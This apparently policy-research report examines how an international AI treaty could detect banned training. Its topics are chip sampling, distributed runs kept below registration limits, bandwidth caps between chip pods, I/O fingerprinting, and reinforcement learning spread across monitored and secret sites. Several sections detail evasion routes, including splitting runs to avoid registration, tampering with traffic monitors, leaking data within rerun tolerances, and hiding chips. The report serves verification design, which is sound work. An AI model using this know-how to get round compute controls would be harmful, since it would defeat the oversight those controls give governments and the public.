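Whether inspecting one site can reveal a violation depends largely on the rule. If an agreement only caps the total FLOP of a run, each of ten sites may look like a legal training job, and inspectors with power readings and a chip count could miss all of them. If operators must declare every training job above a much lower size, as in the draft treaty, inspectors only have to notice undeclared training. They could do that about as well at one of ten sites as at a site hosting the whole run, so spreading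 the run would mostly give them more chances to catch it. The same is true if the chips themselves are undeclared, since an unregistered cluster is already a violation.

More visits help, but how much depends on whether the chance of recognizing the run at one site is independent of the chance at the others. If it is, and inspectors used all 20 of the draft treaty's yearly challenge inspections on different sites chosen at random from the 100, the chance of exposure would be 20% for the single-site run and 18% for the run at ten sites with a recognition rate of 10%. However, an operator would probably use the same software and cover story everywhere. In the worst case, inspectors have a 10% chance of seeing through the disguise, and if they fail at one site they fail at every site. The 18% then drops to 9%, and no number of visits can raise it above 10%. Using several inspection methods would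 help more than repeating the same one.

Real inspectors would also follow tips, purchase records and intelligence rather than choose sites at random, and spreading a run across ten sites adds staff and suppliers who might give it away. Longer runs leave more time for discovery. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* predicts that the risk of discovery will build up over time and push violators toward shorter runs.

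### Sampling chips instead of sites

Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by choosing chips at random instead of buildings, as Shavit proposed. Suppose each of the 100 sites has 1,000 chips and a banned run uses 1,000 chips in total. Those chips are 1% of the total whether they fill one site or make up a tenth of ten sites, so spreading the run doesn't change the odds that a randomly chosen chip is part of it.

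Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips to inspect, which in simplified form is:

chips to inspect = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − r × c)

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, r is the share of all chips that take part in the run, and c is the chance that a participating chip has saved its weights at least once. If chips save their weights every ten days on average, c is 95% after 30 days. In the example, inspectors would have to check about 240 of the 100,000 chips for a 90% chance of catching the run.

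Those chips would be spread over about 90 of the 100 sites. Shavit suggests operators could send the selected chips to a neutral location, which would save travel and keep inspectors out of sensitive buildings. Because the chips store their own records, stopping the run before an inspection wouldn't erase the evidence. Several companies or countries might each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit recommends sampling all owners' chips as a single pool.

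This method depends on the unsolved transcript check and on logging features that many existing chips lack. It also requires more inspectors to catch smaller runs. Shavit estimated that with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, about 232 inspectors could catch runs of roughly 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of their completion, with 90% probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same calculation, catching runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors.

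## Spreading a run over sites too small to be registered

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. An operator could avoid registration by dividing a run among many groups of chips, each too small to require it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents don't have to be registered. The most detailed test of whether such a rule can stop a large run is *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a May 2026 paper by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty.

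### What the draft treaty requires operators to register

The draft requires registration of any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if any of these conditions is true:

- they are in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gbps;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

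Under the last condition, sites that train one model together form a single cluster, however slow their links are. An operator with 34 sites of 16 chips each would have an unregistered cluster of 544 chips. The draft also forbids parties from splitting a cluster to avoid registration. The scheme Rahman studies is therefore already illegal under the draft, but it is difficult to prove. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that if inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

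Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because a group of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Very few individuals own that many chips, and a lower limit would be harder to enforce, although they say it may have to fall to 8. They chose 25 Gbps because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. When they wrote the rule, most developers considered ordinary connections too slow for training large models. Low-communication training has weakened that assumption. Rahman gives each site only 100 Mbps, or 3.4 Gbps across all 34 sites.

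### How the efficiency model works

Rahman built a simulator that starts with the number of operations the chips perform and subtracts what the operator loses by spreading them out:

local-equivalent compute = operations performed × η

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

Local-equivalent compute is the amount of computing that would achieve the same training at a single site. Each part of η is a number between 0 and 1:

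- **Infrequent exchange (η_H).** Rahman models this factor as 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. With 50 steps between exchanges, the run keeps about 91% of its computing.
- **Compression (η_comp).** Rahman sets this at 0.99, based on Covenant-72B, whose developers compressed updates by a factor of 146 with almost no loss of quality.
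- **Replica divergence (η_rep).** Averaging the work of many replicas is less effective than training one model on all the data. This factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. It falls as the number of replicas grows and rises with the size of the model.

If the operator splits one copy of the model across several sites, another factor accounts for the loss from compressing the intermediate results the sites exchange.

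The simulator then corrects for models that are too small for the computing spent on them:

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

A small site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Once the model reaches that size, the operator can use more computing only by training it on more data, which helps less and less. The factor χ compares the result with that of a model whose size and data are in the best proportion.

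In Rahman's case with 34 sites, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying by an η of 0.37 gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, and multiplying that by a χ of 0.625 leaves 6.4 × 10^24. The finished model would be about as good as one trained in a single data center with less than a quarter of the operations.

### What it would cost to pass each threshold

Rahman used the simulator to find the cheapest hardware for several amounts of local-equivalent compute, with runs of up to 740 days. The last column shows the cost divided by the quality-adjusted compute.

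| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Cost per 10^24 quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (draft treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.2 million |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | $4.8 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 | $12 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | $37 million |
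| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 | $122 million |
| 10^26 (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | $181 million |

The costs cover chips, servers and other cluster hardware, but not electricity, buildings or staff. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train them.

Going from the 10^25 case to the 10^26 case multiplies the hardware cost by 124 but the quality-adjusted compute by only 3.3. The largest case uses about 75,000 chips spread over 4,706 sites and takes up to two years. In one building, that many H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 16 days at half of peak speed and 8-bit precision. These figures imply that the spread-out chips would be idle most of the time, because each copy of the model is divided between two sites that have to exchange intermediate results over slow connections.

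Rahman estimates that spreading a 10^25 run across sites costs about three times as much as training in one place. The cost depends on connection speed. Reaching 10^25 would cost $13 million if every site had a 1 Gbps connection, and $2.8 billion if every site had 10 Mbps.

The European and Californian figures, $31 million and $3.8 billion, are what evasion would cost if governments combined those laws' compute thresholds with the draft treaty's registration rule. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who exceed 10^26. Neither law creates a register of small clusters, so a developer who only wanted to avoid those laws would not need to divide its chips this finely.

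Laws may also count compute differently from the simulator. The draft treaty counts every operation the chips perform, including wasted ones. By that count, about 13 sites, instead of 34, could pass 10^25 operations in two years, though they would produce a worse model than the limit was meant to prevent.

### How well the results hold up

The table doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training on unregistered hardware can produce models as capable as those at the current frontier. Even the $3.8 billion case provides the equivalent of only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP after the quality correction, which matches the estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, and is less than a third of the estimate for GPT-5. An operator using today's methods could build a better model than GPT-4 with the same amount of computing, but companies with large data centers have those methods too, and far more computing.

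Rahman considers the correction too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often choose to train a small model on extra data so that it is cheaper to run afterward. That argument is reasonable for the 10^25 case, where the model gets seven times as much data as the best proportion would require. It is less convincing for the 10^26 case, where the model gets 51 times as much.

That much data may not exist. At six operations per parameter per token, the 10^26 case would need about 235 trillion tokens to train its 180-billion-parameter model, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used 14.8 trillion. Rahman acknowledges that the simulator assumes more unique text than developers have so far been able to collect from the open web, and that repeating data would make the model somewhat worse.

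The result for 10^24 is much more solid. A run of that size needs only two replicas and a model of 91 billion parameters, not much larger than Covenant-72B, and the quality correction is a reduction of only 2%. However, spreading the run out matters little here, since a single unregistered group of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 in the same two years. A second group mostly provides a margin for lower efficiency.

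All these cases depend on very long runs, which make sense only if AI progress is slow. When chips and methods improve quickly, a developer who waits and starts later can overtake one who started early. Rahman estimates the longest run worth attempting with this formula:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

The growth rates are continuous, so each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At current rates, the answer is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow yearly growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which gives 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03), or about two years.

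An operator who feared discovery would want to finish sooner. Rahman says an operator could still reach the thresholds in six months. But the cheapest networks in the table would do only a quarter of the work in that time, and would need at least four times as much hardware to meet their targets.

### Newer evidence on large numbers of replicas

Rahman fitted the main loss factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, but the larger cases use up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman is confident that operators could cross the thresholds but considers the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. Dividing each copy of the model between sites adds to the uncertainty. With eight sites per copy and cautious assumptions about compression, the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site network is about half of Rahman's best guess.

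Replica divergence is the largest loss in most of the cases. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested it with many more replicas, up to 128, comparing DiLoCo with their own variant, IsoLoCo. The replicas' combined update is usually much stronger in a few directions than in the rest, and IsoLoCo evens it out before applying it. The table shows how much higher or lower each method's loss was than with data parallelism and the same amount of computing.

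| Replicas | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.4% | +0.3% | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +3.9% | +5.1% | +1.6% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +6.3% | +8.7% | +3.2% |
| 128 | +16.5% | +9.7% | no result | no result |

These penalties are large. With 64 replicas, DiLoCo brought the 512-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.863. Data parallelism brought the smaller model to almost the same loss, 2.881, with about an eighth of the computing. By this rough comparison, DiLoCo wasted more than four-fifths of its computing, and IsoLoCo wasted about half.

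*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty also depends heavily on the optimizer each replica uses between exchanges. If the total batch size is fixed, adding replicas leaves each one with less data per step and therefore noisier gradients. Some optimizers handle this noise much better than others. With 96 replicas, the best reduced the degradation by as much as 6% compared with existing methods. The gap to data parallelism also narrowed as models and datasets grew.

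These results suggest that Rahman may be overestimating the losses from divergence. In the simulated 34-site case, divergence wastes about 60% of the computing for a model with 160 billion parameters. The penalty normally shrinks as models grow, yet IsoLoCo wasted less than that with a model about 300 times smaller and nearly twice as many replicas. But the largest model Horoi and colleagues trained had 1 billion parameters, and they tried it only with eight replicas. Nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to large models on dozens of sites.

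### The memory limit

The original draft set the registration threshold by computing speed alone. Chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed, so a site could stay below 16 H100-equivalents and still have 4,000 GB of memory, over three times the memory of 16 H100s. Extra memory lets each site hold a larger model, which reduces the quality penalty. Rahman proposed also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues have added this limit to the draft.

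According to Rahman, the limit cuts the largest model that an unregistered site can train on its own from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. This is based on 14 bytes of memory per parameter, as in a full checkpoint. The limit would not affect most ordinary users, since research workstations with four to eight chips and standard eight-chip servers with 640 GB are well below it.

MIRI has published two estimates of how much the change would raise an evader's costs. Its April 2026 post says the limit "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models, while Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Both say the evader would need about five times as many sites. The post summarized the research before publication and doesn't specify the size of the run, so the figures may describe different cases.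 The paper's figure is better to use because it applies to a stated amount of compute.

The amendment makes no difference in the $1.6 million, $2.3 billion and $3.8 billion cases. Their sites already have exactly 1,280 GB each, so all three networks would remain unregistered at the same price. The memory limit affects only the three cases that cost from $31 million to $441 million. It changes nothing at 10^24, where the draft treaty sets its ban.

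In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks a memory limit might be enough to deal with distributed training. If it isn't, Barnett suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. At the treaty's limit, lowering the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 would probably have a modest effect, because an operator would need about four sites instead of two, with roughly the same number of chips in total.

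Better algorithms would undermine the threshold more than better networking would. Scher and colleagues note that if training efficiency kept tripling each year, the threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two years to give the same protection. The draft treaty therefore restricts research on better algorithms as well as the number of chips.

### Whether small sites can reach the frontier

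Epoch AI agrees with Rahman that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible. Extrapolating from results with eight replicas, it estimates that a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a centralized one. Rahman's simulator predicts a similar increase at only 625 sites.

Epoch AI's doubts are about whether decentralized projects can gather enough chips. The computing used in their largest runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, they would need about five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI used two earlier projects to judge whether they could grow that much:

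- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.
- The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for a gigawatt AI data center, which could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

These comparisons suggest that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, though Epoch AI still expects them to remain behind the frontier this decade. This doesn't contradict Rahman, who assumes a well-funded developer that buys all the chips itself.

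Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the AI publication Transformer in 2025 that fears about distributed training were overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, so governments can track their chip purchases even if the chips are in many places. The article also argues that splitting a run among small sites would require huge amounts of fiber to connect them, which would be easy to notice.

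The argument about fiber is now much weaker, since Google DeepMind's run across four regions needed links of only 2 to 5 Gbps. The argument about ownership still holds for the largest runs, because few organizations can buy 75,000 chips, but it fails at 10^25 FLOP, where an evader needs about 544 chips and $31 million, which thousands of companies could afford.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole idea of governing AI compute. In *It's just distributed computing*, he argues that what people call AI is a varied set of applications running on a worldwide system of connected computers. According to the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Mueller believes that governing AI compute as a general capability would require total control of that system, which he considers unrealistic at best. The survey calls this the strongest skeptical position in the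 literature.

Mueller's objection applies to attempts to govern all AI, and a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is narrower. Even in Rahman's cases, the operator needs between 32 and about 75,000 specialized chips, which only a few factories make, and can't replace them with ordinary office computers. But the objection becomes stronger as the threshold falls. Barnett writes that if algorithms kept improving, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, which would probably make compute limits unworkable.

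### Private actors and states

Cost is a deterrent for private actors in the larger cases. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers describes the costs as unappealing but not prohibitive for those with a strong incentive to develop frontier AI. Rahman also expects authorities in market economies to notice chip purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but they are less likely to notice $1.6 million in purchases. Under the draft treaty, governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales but would not have to register every chip.

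The number of people involved also depends on the size of the run. In its April post, MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and says the operator could never be sure that everyone would stay silent. Rahman's table has far fewer sites, with 4,706 in the largest case and two at the treaty's limit. A handful of people could run two sites, so a leak would be much less likely.

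A government could easily afford any of these networks, and it may already own the chips. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centers. A government would need very few of the world's chips. The 10^25 case uses 544, or about one in 29,000 of the roughly 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated existed in late 2025.

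But a government has less reason than a company to use such small sites. It doesn't have to hide from its own police, tax authorities or power companies, so it could put the same chips in one undeclared building and avoid most of the losses in Rahman's model. At half of peak speed, 544 H100s in one place could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven months instead of two years. The registration threshold therefore matters most for private developers, while the larger risk between states is an undeclared site well above it.

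## Limits on the links between sites, and why reinforcement learning is a harder case

A government that wanted to train a banned model could also use its declared data centers and misreport what their chips are doing. Inspectors know where those chips are and can control the cables. An interconnect limit caps the data rate between groups of chips at a level that hinders training but still lets a model serve users.

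The cap relies on a large difference in traffic between training a model and serving users. Groups of chips that train a model together have to repeatedly exchange a number for every parameter. Groups that serve users each run their own copy of the model and don't need to communicate with each other. They only receive questions and send answers, at about two bytes per token of text.

Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that manufacturers build chips into fixed sets, with fast connections inside each set and slow ones to everything else. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use. The operator would install special networking equipment around each group of chips, or pod. Inspectors would check the equipment through visits and security cameras, without needing to see the operator's code, data or weights.

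### Setting the cap

Scher and Thiergart illustrate the calculation with Llama 3.1 405B. Meta mostly used 128 chips per replica to train that model, so Scher and Thiergart assume pods of 128 chips. A 16-bit gradient is about 810 GB and a training step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send and receive 131 GB per second. To allow for low-communication training, they assume pods exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100, which lowers the rate to 13.1 MB per second.

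Their estimate of the bandwidth needed for inference starts from a published test in which 16 chips read 5,000 tokens of input per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would read 40,000 tokens per second, which takes 85 kilobytes (KB) per second at 17 bits per token. Writing answers is slower and takes about 17 KB per second. They propose a cap of 1 Mbps, or 125 KB per second, in each direction. This is enough for inference but would make low-communication training about 100 times slower.

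The cap should also stop pods from training a model split between them by layer. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 pods each hold some layers of a very deep model and pass intermediate results along. A 1 Mbps link can carry the results for only 12.5 tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

The inference estimate is already dated. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts current systems at up to 10,000 tokens per second per chip, so a group of 72 chips could need 1.4 MB per second. Average use is much lower. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer cites figures for Google of 480 trillion tokens a month and roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, or about 60 tokens per second per chip, although some of those chips were presumably training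 models.

| Activity | Data rate per group | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 128 chips | 131 GB/s | 1 Tbps |
| Low-communication training, 128 chips | 13.1 MB/s | 105 Mbps |
| Text inference, 72 newer chips at full speed | 1.4 MB/s | 12 Mbps |
| Proposed cap | 125 KB/s | 1 Mbps |
| Text inference, 128 chips, 2024 estimate | 85 KB/s | 0.7 Mbps |

A 1 Mbps cap would therefore hold back the most efficient servers. If inspectors raised it to 12 Mbps, low-communication training would be about nine times too slow instead of 100. The real margin is probably wider, because faster chips finish training steps sooner and so have to exchange updates more often. Scher and Thiergart offer their number as an illustration and expect inspectors would need to adjust the cap as methods change.

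Capping a pod's outside links doesn't limit training inside it. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume for the draft treaty, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months and 10^26 FLOP in 25 years. Pods of this size could therefore be used to enforce a high threshold, but the draft treaty's limit would require much smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that about ten chips could run some of the best models, though less efficiently than a larger pod could.

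### Loading models and moving checkpoints

The cap also makes it impractical to load a model, which an operator must do before serving anyone. At 1 Mbps, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest equipment with a physical switch that allows fast transfers occasionally, such as once every 48 hours.

Outside those periods, the same cap would stop an operator from moving a run to another site. A 12 TB checkpoint would take three years to leave a single pod, and even the 1.3 TB checkpoint of Lablup's model would take four months. A data center with 10,000 chips has about 78 pods. If each sent a different part of the 12 TB checkpoint, the transfer would still take two weeks, far longer than the 24 hours' notice of a challenge inspection.

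The fast transfers are a weak point, since 12 TB takes only four minutes at 400 Gbps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that operators first load the weights onto a trusted server, where inspectors confirm that the model is allowed. They also point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction, so inspectors could lift the cap on incoming data and keep it on outgoing data. This would stop a checkpoint from leaving over the network, but not on hard drives.

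### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the mechanism on two servers with two NVIDIA A100 chips each, connected by a 100 Gbps link. A small program on each server recorded that server's network traffic every 15 seconds while the servers ran different training and inference jobs.

Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, sent about 2 GB per second between the servers and more than 10 TB in total. When the servers used DiLoCo and exchanged data every 500 steps, the total fell to about 100 GB. But this traffic came in bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second, at least 15,000 times the average of about 10 KB per second for text inference. An alarm set at 1 MB per second easily caught the bursts.

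Scher and Thiergart had worried that a cap might rule out models that generate images or video. In the test, image generation peaked at about 700 KB per second, and video generation used less bandwidth because each clip took longer to compute. Both stayed below the alarm level, but that level is eight times the 1 Mbps cap. Image generation would have exceeded the cap even on this tiny cluster.

The test used the original form of DiLoCo. Newer versions compress the updates and spread them over time, so their traffic would be harder to distinguish from inference traffic. The estimate of 13.1 MB per second already allows for compression and is well above the alarm level, but it applies to a model with 405 billion parameters, and a smaller model would send less.

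The biggest limitation is that the measuring software ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could have changed the numbers before an inspector saw them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version trivial to fool. The software also measured only the main network connection and the connections inside each server. The experiment used four chips running small models, so it can't show what traffic looks like in a production cluster, where a single copy of a model may use dozens of chips. It also didn't include reinforcement learning or LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's weights and therefore exchanges less data.

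Separate hardware would be harder to tamper with. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a project called Amodo has built a prototype that limits bandwidth for individual trays of chips. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden connections. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 Mbps, about the speed of a 5G phone connection, could be enough to include a pod in a training run. They suggest enclosing pods in metal cages that block radio signals.

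### Declared clusters and the ordinary internet

Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* seems to contradict these results, because it lists bandwidth caps among the measures that are probably ineffective and recommends against them. But in more specific ratings, Rahman judges that caps would be highly effective against private actors if a government could impose them, though they would do little against states and would be an extreme burden on everyone else.

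These views are compatible because they concern different links. Scher and Thiergart, like Sarbakysh and Moskvin, want to limit links in declared clusters, where inspectors know which cables exist and normal work needs little bandwidth between pods. Rahman is concerned with undeclared sites that use the ordinary internet. Each would send less than 40 Mbps, below the average American upload speed of 57 Mbps. To limit that traffic, a government that doesn't know which customers have AI chips would have to slow everyone's connection.

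Rahman also considers it very unlikely that internet providers could find such sites by monitoring traffic. Nearly all internet traffic is encrypted, and operators can mask its patterns. Interconnect limits are therefore useful only for chips that inspectors have already found.

### Recording what crosses a link

A cap limits how much data crosses a link, but inspectors may also want to know what the data is. To find out, they would need devices on the cables called network taps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes taps on individual chips as very difficult to install. Taps between servers or racks are more practical, though they reveal less about what the chips are doing.

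Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device for the outer edge of a data center, where all traffic enters and leaves. It would work as follows:

1. The device computes a hash of the data that passes through and sends inspectors only the hashes. The operator keeps the data itself.
2. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
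3. The facility reruns the work to see whether the declared model really produces those answers, without showing the data to the inspectors.

If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the signals in the fiber, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other supplied. The device would also standardize the timing and technical details of messages to make it harder to hide information in them.

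Nobody had built a full version of the design when it was published, and the design has a significant gap. Different chips and settings round numbers differently, so a rerun may not reproduce an answer exactly, and inspectors have to accept small mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to leak about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 Mbps, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. The researchers expect software that makes results exactly repeatable to close much of the gap, and report that DeepSeek has released such software for a frontier model. The design doesn't limit hidden data coming into the data center.

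### Reinforcement learning at many sites

Caps and taps are easier to use when training looks different from inference. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is inference, because the model makes many attempts at tasks such as math problems for each update to its weights. Chips that only generate attempts don't need to exchange gradients.

An operator can therefore have many sites generate attempts and a few compute the updates. The generating sites send the text of their attempts to the training sites, which send back new copies of the weights. According to Epoch AI, developers often train on attempts from a version of the model that is two to five steps out of date, so generation can continue while new weights are on their way.

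*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind by Prime Intellect. The company started with QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further using attempts from contributors' machines around the world. Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems. A central cluster used these attempts to update the weights eight times, which took about 22 minutes. Relay servers then sent out the new weights (62 GB) in an average of 14 minutes, at about 590 Mbps.

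The training chips were rarely idle because they could use attempts that were two rounds old. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster. The model improved only slightly. Its score on a math competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its instruction-following score fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues say large gains were difficult because QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning. The run is better evidence that distant sites can share the work than that they can produce a much stronger model.

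### The data rate for one run

If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the longest target the developers set, and each token takes two bytes, the attempts for one round total 82 MB, or an average of 0.5 Mbps for all the sites combined. Sending the full weights every 22 minutes takes about 376 Mbps for each site.

Most of the weights don't need to be sent. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights that inference servers use are unchanged after an update. Reinforcement learning changes weights in very small steps, and most of these don't change the servers' 16-bit weights until enough of them have added up in the trainer's 32-bit copy. By sending only the 16-bit weights that have changed, the trainer can reduce the data for a model with 7 billion parameters from 14 GB to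 140 MB, and the servers end up with exactly the same weights as if it had sent them all.

The next table applies this to INTELLECT-2, assuming a hundredfold reduction. The last row shows what two sites would send if they shared the eight updates through ordinary data parallelism.

| What travels in each round | Size | Average rate | Time at 1 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of all attempts | 82 MB | 0.5 Mbps | 11 minutes |
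| Changed weights, to each site | 0.62 GB | 3.8 Mbps | 83 minutes |
| All weights, to each site | 62 GB | 376 Mbps | 5.7 days |
| Gradients for eight updates | 496 GB | 3 Gbps | 46 days |

Under a 1 Mbps cap, the text would pass easily, but sending the changed weights would take about four times as long as a normal round. It could take closer to eight times as long, because more weights change over eight updates than over one. Miahi and Belilovsky found that over 98% of weights still looked the same after eight updates, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Either way, the slowdown is much smaller than the hundredfold one Scher and Thiergart wanted, and the sites could keep generating attempts with older weights while they waited for the new ones. Under the same cap, data parallelism would be about 3,000 times slower than normal.

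Companies have commercial reasons to develop these methods. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), the coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2 model with inference clusters in different regions, which rebuilt new versions of the weights from a chain of changes kept in ordinary cloud storage. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a similar system, with a central training cluster and inference spread over several cloud providers. An operator can also divide the updates among several training sites. Miahi and Belilovsky cut the traffic between such sites to less than a seventeenth of what DiLoCo needs, with equally good results on math problems.

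Power readings would be less useful at a site that only generates attempts, because the chips there really are doing inference. Inspectors would have to find out which model the chips are running and where the attempts are sent.

### Monitored inference and hidden updates

Clymer considers a government that lets inspectors monitor 95% of its AI chips and keeps 5% in secret data centers. The monitored chips would generate attempts, an activity that looks like permitted inference, and the secret ones would compute the updates. Clymer thinks 5% could plausibly go unnoticed, since intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden tanks, warheads and other weapons had a median error of 15%. If the scheme worked, bandwidth caps and existing tap prototypes might hardly slow training.

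The government would still have to get new weights into the monitored data centers. Clymer assumes a cap of 100 KB per second. At that rate, a 3 GB model takes about eight hours to upload. Clymer expects a delay of a few hours to be tolerable, because attempts are getting longer and developers can train on somewhat outdated ones.

Getting the attempts out is harder, because they come from a model the government hasn't declared. If inspectors rerun a sample of the outputs on the declared model, these attempts won't match. Clymer estimates that current prototypes tolerate a mismatch of about 1%, so roughly 1% of the output could be undeclared attempts. Clymer argues this might be enough, since most attempts teach a model little and the secret data centers could process only the best 5%.

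This part of the argument is doubtful. Clymer also cites an experiment in which results began to get worse when developers kept only one attempt in 16, or about 6%, so keeping 1% would probably make them noticeably worse. INTELLECT-2 used about 18% of its computing for updates, so a government with only 5% to spare for them would have to generate far more attempts for each update.

Hiding 5% of the chips is also harder for a large program. If a government has a million chips, 5% is 50,000, and Scher and colleagues expect a cluster of that size to be fairly easy to find. If it has 20,000, it only needs to hide 1,000, and they aren't sure inspectors could find those.

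The scheme also needs a capable model to start from. Building one from scratch still requires the long first phase of training, in which sites exchange gradients or weight changes and a cap on the links between them has its full effect. But many capable models already exist, and further training can improve them. The draft treaty limits that further training to 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in a little over a day.

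### Stricter checks on inference

Clymer proposes three stricter measures and believes that any one of them would probably make the scheme impractical with current algorithms:

- **Accounting for more than 95% of computing or memory.** Inspectors would rerun some of the declared work, estimate how much computing or memory all of it needed, and compare this with what the servers have. Less than 5% would be left for secret work, so the monitored chips would add little to what the secret data centers could do alone.
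- **Erasing memory every few minutes.** Inspectors would make the servers fill nearly all their memory with data that can be checked, then let the operator reload the approved model over a fast link. At 100 KB per second, only 6 MB of a secret model could arrive in a minute. The check would have to cover more than 99.99% of memory, because a 1 GB model takes up only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 recent chips.
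- **Reducing unexplained output to less than 0.01%.** At most one attempt in 10,000 could then get out, far fewer than in any published reinforcement learning method that Clymer had seen.

No one had demonstrated any of these at the required level when Clymer wrote the article. In a later note, Clymer considered them feasible on short notice and expected some prototypes within months, with the memory check and the reruns the most likely to work. For the reruns, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a leak of about 0.5% of the output's capacity, which is 50 times Clymer's target.

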